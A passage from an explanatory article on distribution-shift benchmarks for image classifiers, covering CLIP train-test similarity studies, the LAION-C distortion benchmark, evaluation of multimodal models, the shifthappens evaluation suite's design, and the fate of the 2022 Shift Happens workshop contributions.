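- **Only the style was in the training data.** The model has trained on other pencil drawings, but none like this one. It still has to generalise, but not from photographs to drawings, which is what the test set was meant to measure.

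Comparing files is enough to find identical copies. Finding cropped copies requires a similarity measure, and finding images in a particular style requires a classifier that recognises that style.

### Removing the images most similar to the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used a CLIP model to encode images as vectors and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They then counted the test images with a near-duplicate in each training set:

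| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet (classes shared with ImageNet) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ImageNet-Sketch has the most near-duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have one. Even if a model got all of these images right only because it had trained on the near-duplicates, its accuracy would be just 3.1 points higher as a result. ObjectNet, whose photographs were commissioned, has no near-duplicates in LAION-400M.

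Images that are similar without being copies could matter more. A CLIP model classified 35% of sketches correctly when their closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. This doesn't prove that the similar images helped, because a typical drawing of a lobster is both more common online and easier to recognise than an odd one. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

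1. They added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a lobster".
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

For example, if the closest ImageNet image to the lobster drawing has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image whose similarity to the drawing is above 0.6 must be removed. The test set is then as far from the new training data as it is from ImageNet.

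Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on that set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.5%. Pruning for all six test sets at once changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on the four other than ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the pruned CLIP would score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The most similar images therefore account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from something else, such as the scale and diversity of its data.

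However, the pruned data still contained many sketches. For ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million of the remaining LAION images had at least 90% of the similarity required for deletion, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet. The method also deletes drawings of lobsters but leaves most drawings of dogs.

### Removing the whole style

The 2024 study removed renditions of every kind. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept fine texture. They used these labels to train classifiers, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted as natural or as renditions were classified correctly. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Using the same classifiers, the researchers found that at least 6.4% of the pruned data from 2023 were still renditions.

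Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. Several test sets contained both photographs and renditions, so they also removed the photographs from the rendition sets and the renditions from the photographic sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
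|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. The strict filter also discarded ambiguous images and more than half of the natural ones, so LAION-Natural differs from ordinary LAION in more than its lack of renditions. But putting renditions back was enough to restore the lost accuracy, as the middle row shows.

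The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. This is plausible, but nobody has run the experiment with 400 million images, the size of the original CLIP's training set.

The 2023 result suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from scale and diversity, while the 2024 result suggests that it comes from exposure to the style. Both make sense if CLIP can transfer a style from one object to another. It could learn from drawings of crabs and dogs how drawings differ from photographs, and then recognise a drawn lobster without having trained on a similar one. Neither study tests this directly, because the pruned data may still include some less similar drawings of lobsters. A better test would remove every drawing of a lobster and keep all the other drawings. Photographs also help somewhat, since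 models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

Shi and colleagues found that most of CLIP's advantage disappears after adjusting for accuracy on images like its training data, which also fits the style exposure explanation. Deleting duplicates from a test set is therefore not enough to make it shifted for a web-scale model. A good score on ImageNet-R still means the model can recognise drawings, which may be all a user needs, but it is weak evidence that the model can handle a style it has never trained on.

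### LAION-C: distortions meant to be rare online

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, because blur, noise and compression are common on the web. *Response Wide Shut?* is one of several papers to make this connection: *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models combining vision and language are fairly robust to many common corruptions, "presumably" because their training data are full of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to create distortions that even web-scale models would find new. They took 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions at five strengths, which gives 131,040 images:

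- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small photographs, each chosen to match the average colour of the area it replaces.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, roughly vertical strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes.
- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
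- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 by 14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern.

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. They easily found images in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for terms such as the corruptions' names. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. LAION-C is also further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of about 70 compared with about 40.

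The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is unfamiliar. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres online, and the code for the glitch distortion was inspired by a public program. Accuracy could also be low because a distortion destroys information, not because it is unfamiliar. The distance compares whole collections, so it can be large even if LAION contains some similar images. If one in 100,000 images in a collection of two billion were glitch art, a model would still train on 20,000 examples. LAION-C seems less familiar than ImageNet-C, but the evidence doesn't show that any of its distortions is entirely new.

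### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on LAION-C, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of its images. They also had 19 students classify 600 images each in a laboratory. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares the students with EVA-G, the model with the best average. Random guessing would be about 6% accurate.

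| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
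| Mean | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. EVA-02, the second-best model, roughly matched the best person on glitched images (78.2%) and did slightly better on vertical lines (58.2%). So the best models match or beat the best people on every distortion except mosaic, where the best person was about four points ahead of EVA-02.

The "best person" in the mean combines different students, since each student saw at most two of the distortions. With about six students per distortion and 300 images each, individual scores have a margin of error of up to six points. That is small compared with EVA-G's lead of at least 17 points over the best person on the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers, but it makes mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images close to a tie. The students also had little time, and they warmed up on different distortions to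 prevent practice effects.

The models' biggest leads may come from using background clues rather than from recognizing objects better. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, so a model may be guessing "boat" from a strip of water. Li and colleagues also suspect such shortcuts. One could check by covering the object completely and measuring how often the model still answers correctly.

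They also measured whether people and models fail on the same images. If p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, error consistency is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a model and a person both have an accuracy of 60%. By chance, they would both be right on 36% of images and both wrong on 16%, so their expected agreement, p_e, is 52%. If they agree on 70% of images, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. The measured values of κ were at most about 0.45, so a model with human-level accuracy can still fail on images that people find easy.

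Training methods can also make a distortion more familiar. The EVA models learned partly by predicting hidden patches of images, which resembles looking past stickers, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the models' success on covered objects. The explanation fits stickers better than geometric shapes, because BEiT-v2, which also trained with hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

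### What artificial distortions can stand for, and for how long

LAION-C includes images that few users will ever give a classifier, such as a dog in a photographic mosaic. Li and colleagues intend it as a proxy for unexpected inputs in general, but they don't show that models with high scores do better on unexpected inputs from real use. That link needs evidence because robustness to older synthetic corruptions was a poor guide to robustness on natural shifts. Researchers could test it by comparing LAION-C scores with accuracy on several newly collected natural shifts, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy.

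LAION-C also ranks models similarly to ImageNet-C, the test it is meant to replace. Across 40 models, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means they agreed on which model was better in about 83% of pairs. The disagreements in the other 17% may reflect robustness to unfamiliar distortions, or other differences such as how well models use backgrounds.

Once a distortion is public, developers can train on it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images, and its mean accuracy over LAION-C's six distortions rose from 57% to 88%. They did this to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, but the result also shows how much exposure could inflate a score. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

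Copies may spread even if everyone respects this request. The code is public, and *Back to Source* (2026) has already used it to distort other datasets for experiments on test-time adaptation. This use is legitimate, but any of those images that end up online could enter a later scrape. Nobody knows how many of them a model would have to train on to gain a noticeable advantage. Keeping one or two distortions unpublished would help detect such training, because a model that improved only on the public ones would probably have learned those distortions specifically.

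### Current multimodal models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024. As of October 2026, newer multimodal models appear to have no published LAION-C scores and no comparable set of scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Claims that current models have solved these shifts, or still fail on them, therefore lack direct evidence.

The closest results from 2026 are for ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports accuracies of 82.4% for GPT-4o, 76.7% for the open model Qwen3-VL and 90.0% for EVA-02 on 625 classes with corrected labels. The researchers left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API.

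Multimodal models answer in words, so their scores also depend on how researchers turn those words into classes. With the original labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to answer with one of 1,000 listed names. It scored 62.0% when it could answer freely and a program picked the class name closest in meaning. Newer models' scores on LAION-C will therefore be comparable with earlier ones only if researchers use the original prompt, which listed the 16 categories with examples.

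*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma models on altered images, but had them answer questions about the images instead of choosing ImageNet classes. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered their scores by about 8 points on one set of questions, and the worst alterations, which included enlarging and elastic stretching, lowered scores by up to 34. Frosted glass and elastic stretching are both in ImageNet-C. Either these two distortions are rarer online than ordinary blur, or models can struggle with distortions they have trained on. In either case, it would be premature to discard ImageNet-C for multimodal models.

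*DistortBench* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.4, which named an image's distortion correctly 51.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This score doesn't measure object recognition, because a model can recognise a dog in fog without being able to name the fog.

### Checking exposure when the training data are secret

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training images, so outsiders cannot repeat the pruning experiments for these models. Three weaker checks are available and work best together.

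When a model's training data isn't public, one can search LAION instead, which is a reasonable stand-in for what a scraper finds. For each test image, one can look up the most similar LAION images, inspect the closest matches by eye and count the copies. A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled images can then estimate how common the style is. Finding many copies is a good reason to suspect exposure, though the developer may have filtered them out. A search that finds no copies is weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because the company may have licensed images or scraped the web more recently. Parts of LAION are also no longer available. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million of its 400 million images because of missing or broken links.

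**Keeping test images private** on the builder's computer ensures that no model has trained on them, though a model may have trained on others in the same style. Outsiders also can't check the labels without the images, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the images to its developer, who might keep them. Keeping only the labels private offers less protection. The corrected labels in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* were unpublished at the time of testing, so no model could have learned them, but the photographs had been public for more than a decade.

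One check is to test the model on images collected after its training cutoff. Commissioned photographs are safest, because a recently uploaded picture may be a copy of an older one. Later rounds of training may also have used data from after the stated cutoff. New images can be harder for reasons unrelated to whether the model has seen them, as ImageNet-V2 showed.

Comparing a commercial model with one whose training data are public can help with this last problem. Suppose the public model has trained on neither an old set of drawings nor a new one, and scores 70% on the old set and 66% on the new. The new drawings are then about 4 points harder for it. If the commercial model scores 74% on the old set and 63% on the new, the same difference in difficulty would explain about 4 of its 11 lost points, and exposure to the old drawings is a plausible cause of the other 7. Different drawings may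 be hard for different models, though, so the comparison needs several public models of similar accuracy. It also can't detect exposure to the style, which would raise the commercial model's score on both sets.

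## Turning a test into a task that any model can run

The code repository of Zimmermann and colleagues lists 12 full contributions from different research groups. The models to be tested run in different programming frameworks, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Connecting each of 12 tests to each of 50 models separately would take 600 pieces of code. The shifthappens suite defines a shared format for images and predictions, so 62 would be enough, one for each test and one for each model.

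### What a model can return

To add a model, someone writes a wrapper, a short program that passes images to the model and converts its output into NumPy arrays, Python's standard tables of numbers. Shift Happens' *Source code for shifthappens.models.base* defines five kinds of output for a batch of N images:

| Output | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | N × k | The model's top k classes for each image, with k at least 5 for standard ImageNet tests |
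| Confidences | N × 1,000 | A score for every ImageNet class |
| Uncertainties | N × 1,000 | How certain the model is of each confidence, as in Bayesian neural networks |
| Out-of-distribution scores | N | How strongly each image appears to show no known class |
| Features | N × d | The internal representation behind the prediction, of any length d |

The format fixes the order of the 1,000 classes but not the scale of the confidences, which can be any real numbers. That is enough to rank the classes, but calibration requires probabilities. Applying the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, would distort the output of a wrapper that already returns probabilities. A model that gave one class a probability of 100% would appear to give it only 0.27%. A calibration task should therefore check that the values in each row lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

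The direction of the out-of-distribution score can also cause errors. The definition implies that higher scores mean unknown objects, but many detectors give higher scores to known ones. If a wrapper doesn't flip the sign of these detectors' scores, an AUROC of 83% becomes 17%.

### Matching tasks to models

Not every model can supply all five outputs, so each task has tags, called mixins, for the outputs it needs, and each model has tags for the outputs it provides. For example, a calibration task has the tag for confidences. When someone evaluates a model, the suite runs through all registered tasks. According to Shift Happens' *Source code for shifthappens.tasks.base*, a task returns None, Python's value for "nothing", if the model lacks a required output.

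Averages have to leave out missing results, because a missing result is not a score of zero. Two models' averages may then cover different tasks, and a model with no results on the hard tasks can look better. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that both models completed.

The compatibility check covers labels, confidences and features, but not uncertainties or out-of-distribution scores. If a task requests one of these from a model that can't provide it, a later check in the model code raises an error, which stops the run unless other code catches it. This can happen even with the suite's own ResNet-50 wrapper, which provides every output except uncertainties. Adding two checks of the same form would fix this.

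### The ImageNet-R example

Shift Happens' *Welcome to the API docs of the ShiftHappens benchmark!* uses ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, to show how a task works:

1. **Register.** A line above the task's code gives its name and data folder and adds it to the suite.
2. **Download.** If the data folder doesn't exist, the task downloads the archive and compares its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the expected one.
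3. **Offer images for adaptation.** A task can give the model unlabelled images before the test. By default it gives none, and models that don't adapt ignore them.
4. **Predict.** The task asks for class labels, receives them batch by batch and joins the batches.
5. **Compute metrics.** It compares the predictions with the correct labels.
6. **Return the result.** A task can report any number of metrics but must name at least one as a summary metric. Here, "accuracy" goes under robustness. Other metrics could go under calibration, for example.

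The suite is designed to average summary metrics within each category, so a higher value should mean better performance on every metric. If a task reported its error rate in the robustness category, making more mistakes would raise a model's robustness score.

Anyone who copies the printed example needs to change several things. Its "accuracy" is an array with one right-or-wrong entry per image, which still has to be averaged. An earlier version of the Shift Happens documentation defined a task's result as a dictionary of single numbers, so an array would not have matched that format. The later format accepts any kind of value.

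Averaging alone may not be enough, because the suite defines labels as an N × k table while the correct answers form a simple list. If k is 1, NumPy compares every prediction with every correct answer, which makes 900 million comparisons for ImageNet-R's 30,000 images. With equally large classes and no predictions outside the 200, the average would be 0.5% however good the model is. The task should compare only the first column and then take the mean:

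`accuracy = (labels[:, 0] == targets).mean()`

The correct answers must also use ImageNet's numbering. A program that reads ImageNet-R from its 200 folders may number the classes from 0 to 199, while the model's answers run from 0 to 999. The printed example doesn't convert between them. Apple's *base_imagenet_shift_dataset.py* (2024), part of a separate software library, requires a conversion list for every such test set, and Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023) builds the one for ImageNet-R. TensorFlow's copy of the dataset already uses ImageNet's numbers. A quick way to check the numbering is to run an ordinary ResNet-50. It should get about 36% right, and a score near zero suggests a numbering error.

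The download step checks the archive only if the folder is missing. If an earlier run stopped halfway through unpacking, the folder exists and the task may run on only part of the data. Counting the images before each evaluation would catch this.

### Variants and saved predictions

Many tests have settings, such as the severity of a corruption. A task can list the allowed values of each setting, and the suite creates a variant for every combination, so one piece of code could produce all 75 versions in ImageNet-C. The documentation gives the example of a maximum batch size of 32, 64, 128 or the whole dataset, which can matter for models that adapt to each batch. If every variant counted separately in an average, a test with 75 variants would have 75 times the weight of a test with one.

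Many tasks also need a model's predictions on ordinary ImageNet, for example to compute effective robustness. The suite runs the model on the 50,000 validation images once, saves all the outputs the model provides and reuses them. According to the documentation, it stores them in a folder named after the model's class in the code. If someone tests two ResNet-50s with different weights through the same wrapper, the second could therefore receive the first one's ImageNet results.

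Suppose the second model has an ImageNet accuracy of 80%, but the saved predictions give 76%. On the line used earlier to explain effective robustness, the expected shifted accuracy falls from 65.6% to 60.8%, so the model's effective robustness is overstated by nearly 5 points. Giving each model its own wrapper class or cache folder prevents this.

### Predictions outside the test's classes

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, but an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000. Suppose the classifier sees a drawing of a lobster and assigns 40% to crayfish, which is not one of the 200 classes, and 35% to lobster. Its answer is wrong if all 1,000 classes are allowed, but right if the task considers only the 200, because lobster then has the highest score.

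Restricting the choice can raise accuracy but not lower it, because a correct class that ranks first among 1,000 also ranks first among the 200. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 drawings correctly and picks a class outside the 200 for another 150. If its highest-ranked class among the 200 is correct for 60 of those 150, accuracy rises from 60% to 66%.

Both rules are reasonable. Apple's code allows all 1,000 classes as answers, which is closer to ordinary use, where the classifier isn't told that some classes can't appear. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes partly so that mistakes would be obvious, and so that annotators wouldn't have to distinguish drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. Allowing all 1,000 answers brings back some of these fine distinctions. The phrase "restricted to 200 classes" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the images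 alone or to the answers as well.

The restricted rule requires confidences, because a list of the top five labels may contain none of the 200 classes and so give no restricted answer. The documented example requests only labels, so it would also need the tag for confidences, which would exclude models that can't supply them. A calibration test would also have to rescale the confidences. If the 200 classes have a total probability of 50%, the lobster's 35% becomes 70%.

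A task should apply the same rule to the drawings and to the ordinary photographs it compares them with. The saved ImageNet predictions include those for the 10,000 validation images of the 200 classes, so a task can apply the rule to these without running the model again.

### When a model adapts to the test

The ImageNet-R example also mixes adaptation with testing, because it loads its test images with the same function that the suite uses to offer images for adaptation. Any model that can adapt therefore receives the test images before it is tested, even if the task's author only wanted to measure ordinary accuracy. Loading the test images through a separate function avoids this.

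Without adaptation, ImageNet-R accuracy measures how well a finished model classifies an unfamiliar drawing, whereas an adapted model's accuracy measures how well it does after processing a large collection of similar drawings. The adapted score is relevant to a company that sorts a big archive, but not to someone who photographs a single tattoo. A published result should therefore state whether the model adapted and, if so, on which images, how many, and in what batches. Reporting the same model's score without adaptation shows how much of the result depends on adaptation.

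A task can also use different images for adaptation and testing. For example, it could let a model adapt to half of the drawings and score it on the other half, or let it adapt to fog and test it on snow.

Adaptation can affect later tasks too. The published task and model code never restores the original weights, so a model adapted to drawings might still be adapted when the next task begins. The safest approach is to load a fresh copy of the model for every task and save its ImageNet predictions before any adaptation. If the weights were restored only at the start of each adaptation, tasks that provide no images for adaptation could still run on a model adapted to an earlier task.

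### Models that answer in words

A multimodal chat model may answer "a cartoon of a lobster" instead of returning 1,000 scores, so the wrapper has to turn the answer into a class number. Robustness Metrics, a library similar to shifthappens, has the same problem. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it can test any model that turns an input into logits, or raw class scores, which rules out models that return only text.

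*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares three ways of turning a model's answers into classes. The table gives accuracy on 625 ImageNet classes with the original labels. For the first two columns, the prompt listed all 1,000 class names. An answer outside the list counts as wrong in the first column, but in the second it is replaced with the class name closest in meaning, according to a text encoder. For the third column, the model saw a few examples of how specific to be and then answered freely, and the encoder matched every answer to a class.

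| Model | List, exact match | List, closest name | Free answer, closest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The method changes the ranking as well as the scores. InternVL3.5 is second with a list and exact matching but last with free answers. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. No single method gives every model its best score, so a method that is fair to one model may put another at a disadvantage. Matching by meaning also introduces errors, and it found a correct class for only 39% of Qwen3-VL's answers outside the list.

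Multiple-choice questions prevent answers outside the label set but make the task much easier. With four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Replacing random ones with classes that another model often confuses with the correct one lowered it by 10–15%. A shifthappens wrapper couldn't create such questions, because one option has to be the correct label and the wrapper receives only the image.

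Scores also depend on the number and order of images in each request, which have no equivalent in an ordinary classifier. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) put several images into each request to save money and generally found no significant loss of accuracy. However, the reasoning model o4-mini did better with fewer images per request, so its 55.9% on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o, may partly reflect the size of the requests. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports that the number and order of images affect accuracy substantially, so one image per request is the safer default for a shared test.

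The list of names in the prompt can also hide the effect of a shift. In the same experiments by Ramachandran and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on ImageNet-R, 7 points higher than on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP scored 93.8% on ImageNet-R and 84.4% on ImageNet. ImageNet-R has fewer classes and they are easier to tell apart, so the higher scores don't mean that drawings are easier for these models than photographs. The baseline should again be accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes, with the same list of names in the prompt.

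Models given the same prompt can still be tested under different conditions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used the same prompt for three models, telling them to reply with exactly one of the 1,000 names and to guess if unsure. Llama-4-Scout always gave its most likely answer, but Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1.0, so it drew its answers at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives "lobster" a probability of 60% and "crayfish" 40%, it names a picture of a lobster correctly every time under the first setting but only 60% of the time under the second.

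A chat model's score therefore depends on both the model and the wrapper. A published score should come with the prompt, the class names, the number of images per request, the temperature, the matching rule and the raw answers. Confidences are harder to obtain if the model returns only text. One could estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but 100 answers for each ImageNet-R picture would take 3 million requests.

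Better matching can't help when the correct answer isn't in the list of classes. ImageNet has no class for "Tyrannosaurus rex", so a wrapper might turn that correct answer into the ImageNet class "triceratops". In a test of out-of-distribution detection, a user would want the original answer. The wrapper could use the distance between the answer and the closest class name as an out-of-distribution score, but someone would first have to check that correct answers about known objects, such as "a cartoon of a lobster", aren't just as far from the closest class name.

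## Recruiting, reviewing and maintaining contributions

A common format lets strangers add tests to one suite, but the organisers still have to recruit contributors, decide which tests are good enough and keep the code working for years. The 2022 workshop took place seven weeks after its submission deadline. Recruiting and reviewing fitted into that time, but merging the tests into one package was still unfinished years later.

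### What contributors had to send

A full submission to Shift Happens consisted of a technical report of two to four pages and some code. The report had to explain why the test was interesting, how the authors had collected the data, how to run the evaluation and interpret its results, and which existing models struggled with it. The code could be a rough version that ran on a single ResNet-50, with a sample of the images. Authors had to supply the complete dataset and a plug-in for the shifthappens package only after acceptance.

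People with an idea but no data could submit an extended abstract of one or two pages with a figure. Reviewers would give them feedback, but the organisers did not plan to add these ideas to the suite.

The low entry requirements make sense, because few people would photograph thousands of objects for a workshop that might reject them. But they left little time for the rest of the work. In Zimmermann and colleagues' timetable, submissions closed on 3 June, authors heard the decision on 13 June, and the final data and code were due on 1 July. The 18 days after the decision are enough to adapt a finished dataset to a new package, but hardly enough to collect and check a new dataset.

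This favoured people who already had a dataset, and the call invited them to resubmit published work. The organisers wanted to gather tests that were scattered across the literature or known to only one research community. Several accepted contributions were already public: *MetaShift* since February 2022, SI-Score since 2020, and the ImageNet-D built from DomainNet since 2021. Because the workshop had no formal proceedings, authors could publish the same work elsewhere later, as Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) did with *ImageNet-Patch* in the journal *Pattern Recognition*.

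Zimmermann and colleagues also said they would refuse any dataset without a stated licence that allowed at least research use. Contributed code fell under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and change it. Such rules matter more for a suite than for a single dataset, because a company may decide not to run the suite at all if one of twelve datasets has unclear terms. Even a dataset with a stated licence may contain photographs from the web that the person who collected them doesn't own the rights to.

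### Who reviewed, and what the difficulty criterion selects

Reviewing was double-blind, but this works less well for resubmitted datasets, which a reviewer may recognise. The field was also small. Six of the 13 programme committee members had written accepted contributions, and six of the seven organisers had co-authored at least one. Organisers co-authored four of the 16 accepted contributions in total. Nothing suggests that anyone reviewed their own work, but people who build tests in similar ways may also agree on which shifts are worth testing.

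The reviewers judged correctness, novelty and difficulty for current models. Shift Happens looked for tasks that people can solve easily but on which "some models fail moderately or spectacularly". The organisers planned to measure difficulty by running a set of standard models, including some trained for robustness.

The criterion keeps out tests that every model already passes, which would do little to distinguish models, but it also biases the suite. Suppose contributors propose ten shifts, and models lose 2 points of accuracy on five of them and 20 points on the other five. If reviewers accept only the hard ones, the average loss is 20 points on the suite, compared with 11 points over all the proposals. The suite's average would therefore overestimate how much accuracy a model typically loses when its inputs change.

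Requiring that people find the task easy also excludes shifts that make it hard for them. For example, most people struggle to tell similar birds apart in fog, which is one reason someone might want a model to do it.

Because wrong labels also lower models' scores, reviewers could mistake them for difficulty, so the check for correctness has to come first.

A suite selected using one year's models could also become much easier for later ones, as ImageNet-A did. Including a few tests that current models pass would help with both this problem and the bias. These tests would show how much performance drops on milder shifts, and could reveal that a new model has lost an ability its predecessors had.

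### What contributors got in return

Zimmermann and colleagues offered three rewards besides a place on the programme:

- Participants could co-author a paper summarising the suite and all its contributions.
- A citation file and a LaTeX command would let users of the suite cite every contribution at once, along with any older datasets on which it was based.
- The organisers could give up to five free conference registrations to outstanding submissions.

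The citation file addresses a problem with shared suites. Someone who runs twelve tests through one package may cite only the package, leaving the people who photographed the objects or checked the labels without credit. Academic careers depend on citations, so this could discourage people from contributing.

Two of the rewards, a workshop talk and free registration, required only acceptance, but the summary paper and citation entries depended on the organisers finishing the suite. An author whose dataset already had its own paper and download page had little immediate reason to spend days adapting the code to someone else's format.

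### Sixteen accepted, twelve planned, no finished release

The programme of Zimmermann and colleagues lists 16 accepted contributions. Three had fifteen-minute talks, the other 13 had two minutes each, and all 16 had posters.

The organisers had promised to include all accepted submissions in the suite, but the repository lists only 12 as planned for it. It omits OOD-CV, *Wild-Time*, *Growing ObjectNet* and *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*. The organisers give no reason. Some may have been extended abstracts, which were never meant for the suite, and others may not have suited it. OOD-CV has ten categories of its own and requires training on supplied images. *Wild-Time*, which studies changes over the years, includes hospital records and news headlines, which an image classifier can't process.

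In August 2025, three years after the workshop, the repository's front page still carried a notice from Zimmermann and colleagues that they were "currently in the process of merging contributions". They had planned to add a citation entry for each contribution after merging its code, but none of the 12 contributions had an entry on that page. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet did, under a separate heading for additional datasets.

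The installable package was no further along. In November 2024, PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python users install software, listed a single file for Shift Happens (2022), an early test version numbered 0.0.1a0. According to its description, users should install the code from the repository "for now", and a package with all the tasks would follow after the workshop. The file's size, 29.4 kilobytes, is little evidence of which tasks it contains, because tasks download their images separately.

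Later pages show no sign of a finished release. In March 2026, the Shift Happens documentation still described submissions to the workshop in the future tense. On co-organiser Evgenia Rusak's workshop page, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that they had "aimed to create" a suite, and as of January 2026 the page had no link to scorecards or a summary paper.

The organisers may still have merged some contributions. Front pages go out of date, and according to its project page, ImageNet-3DCC joined the benchmark in July 2022. But the workshop's pages contain no scorecard, no summary paper and no release beyond the early test version, so researchers who want to use a contribution should look for its authors' own copy.

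The reasons are not public either. Authors received their acceptance before their code had to work in the package, which may have contributed. Requiring a working plug-in for acceptance gives authors a reason to finish it, though fewer may apply.

### Which datasets later researchers used

Researchers have used several contributions outside the suite. The CCC team developed it into the full benchmark used to test RDumb in 2023. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used MetaShift in 2026 to study spurious cues. OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used collection of tests for out-of-distribution detection, uses the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark for ImageNet models, along with NINCO. It's difficult to say how much the workshop helped, because MetaShift and the Semantic Shift Benchmark were public beforehand.

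These are specialised uses, but for a general measure of natural shifts, recent papers still use four test sets from 2019 and 2020. In their comparison of ways to adapt CLIP, Huang and colleagues define natural shifts as ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Ponnock uses the same four for his experiments on attention maps, with ImageNet-C as a secondary test. The potpourri test from 2025 combines three of the four with ImageNet-C. None of these three papers adds a natural shift from the workshop, though three papers are too few to represent the field.

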